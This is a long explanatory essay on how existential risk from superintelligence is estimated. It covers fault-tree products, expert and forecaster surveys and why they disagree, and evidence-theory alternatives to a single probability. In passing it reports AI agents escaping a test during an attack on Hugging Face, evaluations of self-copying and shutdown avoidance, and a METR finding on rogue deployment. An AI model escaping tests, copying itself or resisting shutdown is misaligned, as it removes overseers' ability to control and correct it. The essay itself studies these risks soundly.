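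A single figure such as 40% for a premise doesn't show how unsure a person is about it. An entry in a 2022 essay contest on AI risk tried to correct this by replacing each figure with a range. The entrant, whose background was in health economics, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about premises like Carlsmith's. The survey assumed that somebody would build AGI and set no deadline for the catastrophe. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each premise, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

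Without the ranges, the survey gave a risk of about 19%, but the typical simulation result, measured by the geometric mean, was only 1.6%. Slightly more than half of the results were below 3%, while about one in 20 were 50% or higher.

The typical result is low because one low number greatly reduces the product, and no high number can make up for it. Six steps at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% reduces the product to 0.8%, but changing one to 100% raises it only to 7.8%.

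The mean is much higher because much of it comes from a few very dangerous possibilities. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 90% chance that AI is fairly safe, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a 10% chance that it is very dangerous, with a 50% risk. The typical risk is 1%, but his overall probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%. He should use the 5.9% figure in a bet, so the contest entry's 1.6% shouldn't be read as the probability of a disaster.

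Another problem with picking answers at random is that it can combine an optimist's answer about one step with a pessimist's answer about the next, although people who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about the others. In Ana's example, this would be like choosing again at random, at every step, whether the AI is easy or hard to control, which would again give the mistaken average of 1.6% instead of 27%.

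The simulations were more useful for finding out which questions matter. Answers about whether a misbehaving AI could go on to disempower humanity were among the best for telling low-risk results from high-risk ones. Self-described experts put the chance that people would fail to stop it at about three in four, while the other respondents gave roughly even odds. Research on that step could therefore change people's estimates more than research on whether companies will want to build such systems, because answers to that question were much the same in high-risk and low-risk results.

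### Could anyone make a conclusive case?

*Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) gives three reasons not to expect a conclusive argument for or against the danger. The most convincing argument for it would describe a route to extinction in detail, but publishing that argument could help someone follow the route. A very strong argument would also persuade people to prevent the disaster, which would make the prediction wrong. And any route that people can work out in detail doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find, so people are least able to describe the dangers peculiar to superintelligence.

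Publishing does carry a danger, but experts can still persuade one another in private. Frisch and Peierls's bomb calculation was still secret when it helped persuade the British government. Warnings also affect behaviour in fields other than AI. Climate scientists deal with this by making separate forecasts for different levels of emissions, and AI researchers could likewise estimate the risk with and without particular safety measures.

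A harder limit to overcome is that a fault tree can include only the routes and safeguards its makers have thought of. Reactor engineers find missing branches by studying accidents and near misses, but a superintelligence might find a route that nobody would think of until it was too late. It might also face obstacles that nobody has thought of, so we can't tell whether missing branches make an estimate too high or too low.

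Nielsen takes the risk seriously but dislikes the phrase "probability of doom", because he has heard people at AI companies use it as though their own choices had no effect on the outcome. Barrett and Baum's model partly addresses this complaint, since it shows possible safety measures as decisions people can make.

### What is the calculation good for?

A total calculated from judgements can't be more reliable than those judgements. Comparisons between safety measures can be more reliable than the total. If better testing halved the probability of Carlsmith's third premise and left the others unchanged, his 5% would fall to about 2.6%, and Lifland's 30% would fall to 15%. They could agree that testing would halve the risk even though their estimates of it differ sixfold. The benefit would be smaller if much of the risk came from routes the premises don't cover. If half of it did, better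 testing would remove only a quarter of the total.

People who give each step a probability also commit in advance to a new estimate if the early steps happen. Suppose power-seeking AI systems did $1 trillion of damage and Carlsmith's other early premises had come true. Someone who accepted his last two figures would then have to put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 38%. Garfinkel's figures would give about 23%, and Thorstad's about 0.5%. Anyone who then gave a much lower number than their earlier figures implied would have to explain what had changed since they made them.

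## What do expert estimates show, and how far can they be trusted?

Every calculation of the risk from superintelligence depends on somebody's judgement, so several research groups have instead asked large numbers of people for their own estimates. In the biggest surveys, the typical AI researcher puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5% or 10%. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century well below 1%. These figures come from different people answering different questions, though news reports often treat them as competing estimates of the same quantity.

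### What is p(doom)?

People in the field call their own estimate of the danger their "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". These estimates cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives 99%, while Yann LeCun considers the probability effectively zero.

The term has no agreed meaning or deadline, so these numbers are hard to compare. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed the period to "this decade", which would leave three or four years instead of ten.

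Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC at about the same time that a 10% chance within a decade didn't seem unreasonable. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that he also said "nobody knows how to estimate it". The two remarks are consistent if the 10% is only a degree of belief, but anyone who hears only the number may assume that someone calculated it.

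### The first surveys

In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others substantial.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. They invited about 550 people and received 170 answers. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, they gave 18% to "extremely bad (existential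 catastrophe)" and 13% to "on balance bad".

The 18% average depends heavily on who replied. People from the AGI conferences put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24%, compared with 8% for the most-cited authors and 6% for the Greek researchers. The conference groups made up 36% of the people invited but gave 115 of the 170 answers, probably because Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the conferences. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would lower the average to about 12%.

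People who thought the subject was silly may not have replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then wrote personally to 28 people who hadn't answered, and three replied. Their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected advanced machines later than respondents did, but three people are too few to show much, and the comparison covered only dates, not harm.

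### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. One question, which set no deadline, was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very large numbers.

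About 68% of these researchers thought that good outcomes from machines better than people at every task were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. These views are consistent, since a person can expect an operation to go well and still worry about a 5% chance of dying.

AI Impacts published its newest survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio, a Hungarian financial site, reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the group sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer to the same question was 10%, twice the 2023 figure.

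Opinion changed less than that doubling suggests. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. Across all three versions of the question, about 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance in 2023, and 51% did so in 2024. The answers were also 21 months old when they came out, so they don't reflect how researchers reacted to the attack on Hugging Face or the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

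*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey in which over half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This is a view about what to do, which researchers could hold whether they put the probability of disaster at 2% or 50%.

### The forecasting tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters spent four months making forecasts and trying to change one another's minds. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. The median was 3% among AI specialists and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk as a whole.

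The tournament also included a question about a lesser disaster, in which AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a few years. The superforecasters gave this a probability of about 2%, and the AI specialists gave it 12%. These estimates were four to six times as high as the ones the same groups gave for AI killing everyone.

### Two current panels

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists estimated the chance that before 2100 most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Under the institute's demanding definition, the system must be on sale, outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as that person. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports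 that the median expert gave an 80% chance and, if it happens, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80% but expected it in 2047. The published highlights cover when AGI will arrive and how much it will change society, but they don't include a probability of disaster, so the 80% is not a measure of danger.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered separately, saw a summary of the group's answers, and could then revise their own. The researchers divided AI risk into 24 areas, from fraud and false information to weapons and dangerous capabilities. The experts gave 18 of the 24 areas at least a 10% chance of producing a catastrophe by 2030 if organizations and governments carried on as they were. With cost-effective precautions, five areas were still above 10%, and all 24 were above 5%.

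MIT's threshold for a catastrophe is much lower than the tournament's, so its more alarming numbers aren't directly comparable. Under MIT's definition, a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of something intangible such as privacy or democratic norms. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, and a wave of AI-assisted fraud could qualify without killing anyone.

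### Why the figures can't be averaged

| Study | Who answered | What they had to imagine | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 170 people in four groups | Existential catastrophe, assuming human-level machines | None | 18% (mean) |
| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 5% (median) |
| AI Impacts' newest survey | AI researchers, 2024 | The same | None | 10% (median) |
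| Persuasion tournament | Superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Persuasion tournament | AI specialists | Extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| MIT | 272 experts | A million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or similar | 2030 | At least 10% in 18 of 24 areas (means) |

The estimates in the table differ partly because they are for different outcomes and deadlines, and one person could honestly give a different number for each. Averaging the rows would not give the probability of any one outcome by any one deadline.

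MIT's figures for the 18 areas can't be combined into a total probability because the areas overlap heavily. A single cyberattack, for example, could count under weapons, security failures and dangerous capabilities. If the areas were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Because they overlap, the true chance could be much lower.

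### A 250-fold disagreement

Different questions can't explain all of the spread in estimates, because people also disagree when they answer the same question. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were worried about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*). Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and members of the effective altruism movement suggested the worried participants.

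Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The median initial estimate was 0.10% among sceptics and 25% among worried participants, a 250-fold difference.

They then spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31. At the end the medians were 0.12% and 20%, still about 170 times apart. The debate caused little of even this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to the danger after GPT-4 came out.

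Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the worried group gave 88%.

They disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. But their estimates for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. So much of the 250-fold gap comes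 from disagreement about how soon things will go wrong and whether the result will be extinction or something short of it.

These differences came from two starting points that no single fact could easily change. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what humans did to other large animals and was more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps.

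Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with someone who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring discovery. Her estimate falls to 6.2% if the discovery happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. The best crux the groups shared was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

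In 2026, METR found that companies' internal agents could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment. That comes close to that crux, although "plausibly" and "minimal" leave room for argument. A clear yes might narrow the gap by more than the expected amount, which is an average over both answers. But nobody in the study found a question that was expected to narrow it much.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also found that discussion changed little in the larger tournament, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers suspect that people look for evidence to confirm what they already think, especially when no result can prove them wrong for decades. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few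 years. That evidence is ambiguous, because anyone who thinks the danger begins with superintelligence would forecast the same way. Stronger evidence is that these participants overestimated how worried the others would be.

### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts gave different versions of its questions to randomly chosen groups, so a large difference between groups probably comes from the wording. One group estimated the probability of extinction from future AI advances in general, and another estimated the probability of extinction specifically from humans' inability to control advanced AI. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because loss of control is just one way for AI to cause extinction. Yet the median estimate was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general. Naming a particular cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine.

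The effect on dates was larger. In 2023, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, and Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the difference. In the newest survey, the gap is still 56 years, between 2042 and 2098. Researchers asked for the year when a probability would reach 50% also gave a date half as far away as those asked for probabilities for fixed years.

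The way a question is asked affects estimates of very small probabilities most. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about human extinction by 2100, people who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. People who filled in the blank in "1 in X" gave about 1 in 15 million, which is about 750,000 times lower. Hardly anyone has an opinion settled enough to give the same answer in both formats. A person who writes "5%" may mean only that the risk is small but worth mentioning.

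Wording can also change between the question and the headline. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's announcement of its panel, presented one result as a probability, although panellists had predicted how other panellists would vote. After a reader pointed this out, the institute corrected its report. The average expert thought that 23% of the panel would judge AI in 2030 to be closest to a scenario of rapid progress, which is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance.

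This doesn't explain the gap between the sceptics and the worried participants, since both groups used the same definition for eight weeks, but it does make the decimal places meaningless. The tournament's 0.38% has a 95% confidence interval of 0.10% to 0.75%. That interval measures only how much the median might change with a different sample of superforecasters, not whether superforecasters as a group are right.

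### Who answers?

About 90% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2024 didn't reply. In 2023 most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is mildly reassuring, but two researchers from the same country and career stage can hold opposite opinions about AI. The survey probably also under-represents the leading AI companies, because their researchers now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find people to survey.

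A less carefully chosen sample can produce a very different estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that researchers asked the audience at a public event at Harvard a slightly modified version of AI Impacts' question. The median answer before the event was around 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are more likely than most to worry about it.

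Interviews with insiders also draw on unrepresentative samples. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published conversations with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and that Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. Palisade says that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety researchers are over-represented.

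It is unclear whose opinion should count most. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts, though highly skilled at building systems, knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. They may give low estimates because they have never considered the argument for the risk. Safety researchers have considered it at length, but many chose the field because they already found it convincing.

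### The forecasters' record on AI

Forecasters can at least show how accurate they are on questions whose outcomes are known. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the predictions with those outcomes.

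Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability they had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

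These outcomes weren't independent, because better language models improved every score at once, so it is fairer to count the superforecasters' errors as one large mistake than as four. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' numbers would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. The superforecasters were not sceptical of all new technology. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

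Over all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The typical individual did no better than predicting no change or extending the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

The newer panel may be making the same mistake about AI. In spring 2026, its median expert gave even odds that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. If GPT-6 Astra really succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about a working week, the simplified curve used earlier implies that it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take about ten hours. By that estimate, AI reached the panel's 2030 milestone within a few months of the forecast.

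### Does it matter for 2100?

The institute found a correlation close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions about 2025 and their estimates of long-term risk by 2100.

The underestimates of AI progress count to some extent against the superforecasters' 0.38%, because people who expected AI to improve slowly may also have expected more time to make it safe. But the sceptics in the smaller study already thought powerful AI was 90% likely by 2100. If it arrived 20 years earlier than they expected, their estimate of the risk would change only as far as it relied on having those years. They would still have the same doubts about whether an AI would want to kill everyone, or could.

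Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe wouldn't settle the matter either. The sceptics gave that outcome a 99.88% chance and the worried group 80%, so it would multiply the odds in the sceptics' favour by only 1.25. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right would then give the sceptics a 56% chance of being right.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to guide policy?

The best-known case against using these estimates is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that a probability can come from the record of similar events, from a well-tested theory, or from somebody's judgement. Human extinction from AI has no suitable record and no such theory, so only judgement remains, and they think putting a number on it makes a guess look like a measurement.

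A good forecasting record offers little reassurance about estimates of rare events, because it mostly concerns events that aren't rare. The usual scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating tiny risks. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 50 events that really have a 1 in 10,000 chance. Probably none will happen. The most common rule squares the error, so each forecast would then score 0.0001, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Her record would look excellent even though her estimates were a hundred times too high.

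Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is that when a democratic government restricts what people may do, it owes them reasons they can examine and dispute, especially if the burden falls mainly on some of them. "Experts feel that the risk is 10%" is not that kind of reason. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be worthwhile whether the risk was high or negligible, and don't conclude that governments should ignore AI.

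*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, also cautions against single numbers. It argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, and recommends measures that can express that ignorance, such as Belief and Plausibility.

Defenders of forecasting reply that officials rely on probabilities even when they don't write them down. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that people making complex decisions are already "implicitly making and relying on forecasts". Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the risk of a disaster that a government values at $100 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. A government that accepts those figures but rejects the rule as too expensive is acting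 as if the risk were below that level.

That reply is correct, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate reliable. The sceptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20% are both far above the 0.02% threshold, so both groups would favour the rule. If the rule cost $1 trillion, the threshold would be 2% and the two groups would give opposite advice, so it would matter whose estimate was reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against expensive measures, which are the ones people argue about most.

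Asking for numbers also reveals disagreements that are hidden when people describe a risk in words. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One of the sceptics in the institute's study said that even a 1% risk would be high, so people whose estimates differ twentyfold could all endorse Christiano's sentence. Similarly, American intelligence analysts agreed in 1951 to describe a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When their colleague Sherman Kent later asked what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

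Governments rely on expert judgement about other rare dangers. When a volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat became active in 1995, scientists gave officials probabilities for what it might do next, although it had no recorded eruptions. They gave more weight to colleagues who had done well on test questions with known answers. This is a good precedent for using judgement, but volcanologists had seen many other eruptions and found out within months whether they were right. The tournament's resolved questions could have served as a similar test for AI, but they didn't show whose forecasts for 2100 deserve more weight.

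## Can the uncertainty be stated and acted on without a single probability?

A government has to decide what to do about superintelligence even if it can't tell whose forecasts to trust. Officials can replace the single probability with a range, or with separate measures of the evidence for and against a disaster. They can also look for policies that are worthwhile whether the probability is high or low. These methods make some decisions easier, but they all depend on judgement, and some only make that judgement harder to see.

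### Why RAND did not focus on probabilities

Willis and colleagues chose not to centre their assessment for the US government on probabilities, partly for lack of evidence. For a hazard as new as AI, they expected to have little confidence in any probability, whatever its source, for the foreseeable future. They doubted that even carefully structured interviews with experts would help much.

The other reason was that Willis and colleagues thought ranking very different hazards by expected damage would hide more information than it revealed. Analysts often make such rankings by multiplying each disaster's probability by the damage it would do. But an asteroid estimate relies on evidence from craters and telescopes, while an AI estimate would rely mostly on opinion, and the two numbers would look equally reliable in a ranked list.

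They preferred what some researchers call storylines, which trace how a disaster could unfold, what harm it would do and where people could step in. One of their examples is a severe solar storm. People could rely less on electricity, protect the grid or shut it down when a warning comes, stockpile the large transformers that take a long time to make, and store food for a blackout. Planners can list these measures without knowing how often such storms happen.

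A storyline also separates the steps researchers understand from the ones they don't. The attack on Hugging Face provides evidence about the step where agents get out of a test, but little about a later step where an agent resists a shutdown. Planners can then look for versions of the story in which a proposed safeguard fails.

But a government can't decide how much to spend on the basis of a storyline alone. A finance minister choosing between electrical transformers and AI testing needs some idea of where the money would do more good, which depends partly on how likely each disaster is. A detailed story can also make a disaster seem more likely than it is, as naming a cause seems to have done in AI Impacts' survey.

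### Giving a range

The simplest alternative to a single probability is a range. Cuzzolin (2022), in *The intersection probability*, imagines a gambler facing ten doors, each leading to a room with a differently weighted roulette wheel. Suppose the chance of red is 30% on the least favourable wheel and 60% on the most favourable. A gambler who knows how roulette works but not which room she will enter can say only that her chance of red is between 30% and 60%.

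Ranges can be used in the same calculations as single numbers. Suppose someone puts the chance that anyone builds superintelligence by 2050 at between 20% and 90%, and the chance that it then causes a catastrophe by that date at between 1% and 50%. Multiplying the two low figures and then the two high ones gives a range of 0.2% to 45% for the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050.

A person who knows very little may have to give a probability range from nearly 0 to nearly 1. That range is honest, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do, and it would fit an invented danger equally well. Narrowing it takes the same kind of judgement as choosing a single number, except that two numbers now have to be defended. Someone who can't say whether the risk is 1% or 10% probably can't explain why the bottom of the range should be 1% and not 0.1%.

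### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends two measures from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics also called Dempster–Shafer theory. Belief is how much the evidence supports a claim. Plausibility is how much remains possible after subtracting the evidence against the claim.

Lohn explains Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die. A player has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. Her Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because she knows of only one side with a star. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6, because all three hidden sides might have stars too. If she has to give a single probability, she might say 1/3, since one of the three sides she has seen has a star.

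The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from the hidden sides. If she turned the die over and found one more star, all three figures would become 2/6. The outcome of the roll would still be random, but she would know its probability.

Lohn writes an opinion about AI as a triplet, [C, N, I], where *C* is the support for a catastrophe, *N* is the support for no catastrophe and *I* is ignorance. The three add up to 1. For stars on the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The Belief in a catastrophe is *C*, and its Plausibility is *C* + *I*.

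Partial Belief in a claim therefore doesn't require any Belief that the claim is false. Lohn gives the example of a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The accusation gives 80% Belief in his guilt but no Belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right man. The remaining 20% is assigned to neither, so the triplet is [0.8, 0, 0.2].

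Triplets can also distinguish opinions that would look the same if each were stated as a single probability. Suppose two experts both say there is a 25% chance of catastrophe. One believes that she understands the danger and that the rest is chance, so her triplet is [0.25, 0.75, 0]. The other thinks hardly anything is known, so his is [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. A catastrophe has a Plausibility of 25% for her and 99.7% for him. A government might reasonably respond to her opinion by preparing for a known danger, and to his by paying for research.

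Lohn applies this to the sceptics, who put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, and the worried specialists, who put it at 25%. The triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would reproduce those estimates, yet both groups would have the same Belief in a catastrophe. They would disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they didn't know. Nobody asked either group for triplets, though, and Lohn thinks their arguments suggest that the worried group also saw more evidence for a catastrophe.

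### Combining two experts

Evidence theory includes rules for combining opinions. Suppose expert A's triplet is [0.15, 0.85, 0] and expert B's is [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Neither admits to any ignorance. The analyst multiplies each of A's figures by each of B's:

| | B: catastrophe (0.2) | B: no catastrophe (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03 (agreement) | 0.12 (conflict) |
| A: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17 (conflict) | 0.68 (agreement) |

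The two conflicting cells add up to 0.29. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and scales up the rest to sum to 1. Belief in a catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71, or 0.042, and because there is no ignorance, plausibility is also 0.042. Under Yager's rule, the analyst treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Belief is 0.03 and plausibility is 0.32.

Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, lower than either expert's 15% or 20%, because it treats the experts as independent. It assumes each brings separate evidence that mostly points away from a catastrophe, so together they are more reassuring than either is alone. If they had both read the same papers, the analyst would be counting the papers twice. For experts who share evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which in his example gives a Belief between the two experts' own.

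The result also depends on what the experts mean by the remaining 85% and 80%. If they mean that they don't know, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. These don't conflict, so both rules give a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1.

This difference grows with more experts. Suppose ten independent experts each give a catastrophe 15%. If each expert's remaining 85% is evidence against a catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief of about 1 in 34 million. If the 85% is ignorance, the combined Belief is about 80%. An analyst who has only the ten percentages can't tell which result is right.

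Strong conflict causes another problem, which the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh illustrated with two doctors. One is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. The other is 99% sure that the patient has concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. Dempster's rule then makes it certain that the patient has a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely. Yager's rule gives a tumour a Belief of only 0.0001 and treats the rest as ignorance, which seems much more sensible here.

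### Can a triplet replace a probability?

Someone who has to place a bet or set a budget often needs a single probability in the end, and there are several ways to get one from a triplet. Lohn leaves ignorance out:

p = C / (C + N)

For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], this gives 0.25. Another common method splits the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, which gives 0.001 + 0.498, or about 0.5. Cuzzolin describes a third, based on Plausibilities, which also gives about 0.5. The expert's opinion is the same each time, so the choice of formula alone doubles the probability.

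Lohn's formula is also very sensitive to small changes in support when ignorance is high. If the support against a catastrophe rose from 0.003 to 0.009, the probability would fall from 25% to 10%, although the expert would still be 99% ignorant. For someone with no evidence either way, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Assigning every possibility an equal probability has a different problem, because the answer depends on how the analyst lists the possibilities. If the list is catastrophe and no catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 50%. If the analyst divides catastrophe into human extinction and permanent loss of control, it rises to 67%. In *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, Denœux (2018) describes an investor who treats three economic scenarios as equally likely. If the investor splits one scenario in two, according to whether there is life on Mars,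 a different stock becomes the best choice.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl raises a more basic objection in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990). He argues that Belief is the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which is different from the probability that the claim is true. In his example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and she will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter guesses by tossing a fair coin. Paul has a 50% chance of winning, but his Belief that he will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails guarantees it.

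If Paul learns that the sandwich is ham, his Belief rises to 50%, because one side of the coin would now guarantee a win. The same happens if he learns that it is turkey. Someone who made decisions by Belief might therefore pay to find out what was in the sandwich, even though the answer couldn't affect his chances. Pearl calls this the "spoiled sandwich" effect and doubts that rational decisions can be based directly on Belief.

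The gap between Belief and Plausibility is also not always a good measure of ignorance. Suppose one of three prisoners is guilty, and each is equally likely to be the one. Adam asks the jailer to name another prisoner who is innocent, and the jailer names Bob. Adam's chance of being guilty is now somewhere between 0 and 50%, depending on how likely the jailer was to name Bob if Adam was guilty, which nobody knows. Yet Dempster's rule sets both the Belief and the Plausibility of Adam's guilt at exactly 50%, leaving no gap.

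*Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1999) describes a question that Belief does suit. A teacher may want to know the chance that she will have to work on Tuesday evening because no other timetable is possible. Similarly, a regulator who can't act without proof might want to know the chance that the evidence will prove an AI system dangerous. That chance could be much lower than the chance that the system is dangerous.

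*The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions*, a reply to Pearl's criticism, accepts that his argument is correct given its assumptions, but questions whether the numbers always need a meaning independent of the procedure that produces them. In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl still wanted extensive studies before anyone relied on the method.

Lohn quotes Pearl's praise of belief functions as a "rich language" for describing evidence, but not his next point, that the available rules for combining evidence can't make use of that richness. Lohn does acknowledge that the rules can give strange and varied results, that none is always best, and that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable. They might even do it less accurately than with probabilities, because they have had less practice. His main aim is to help people explain their uncertainty.

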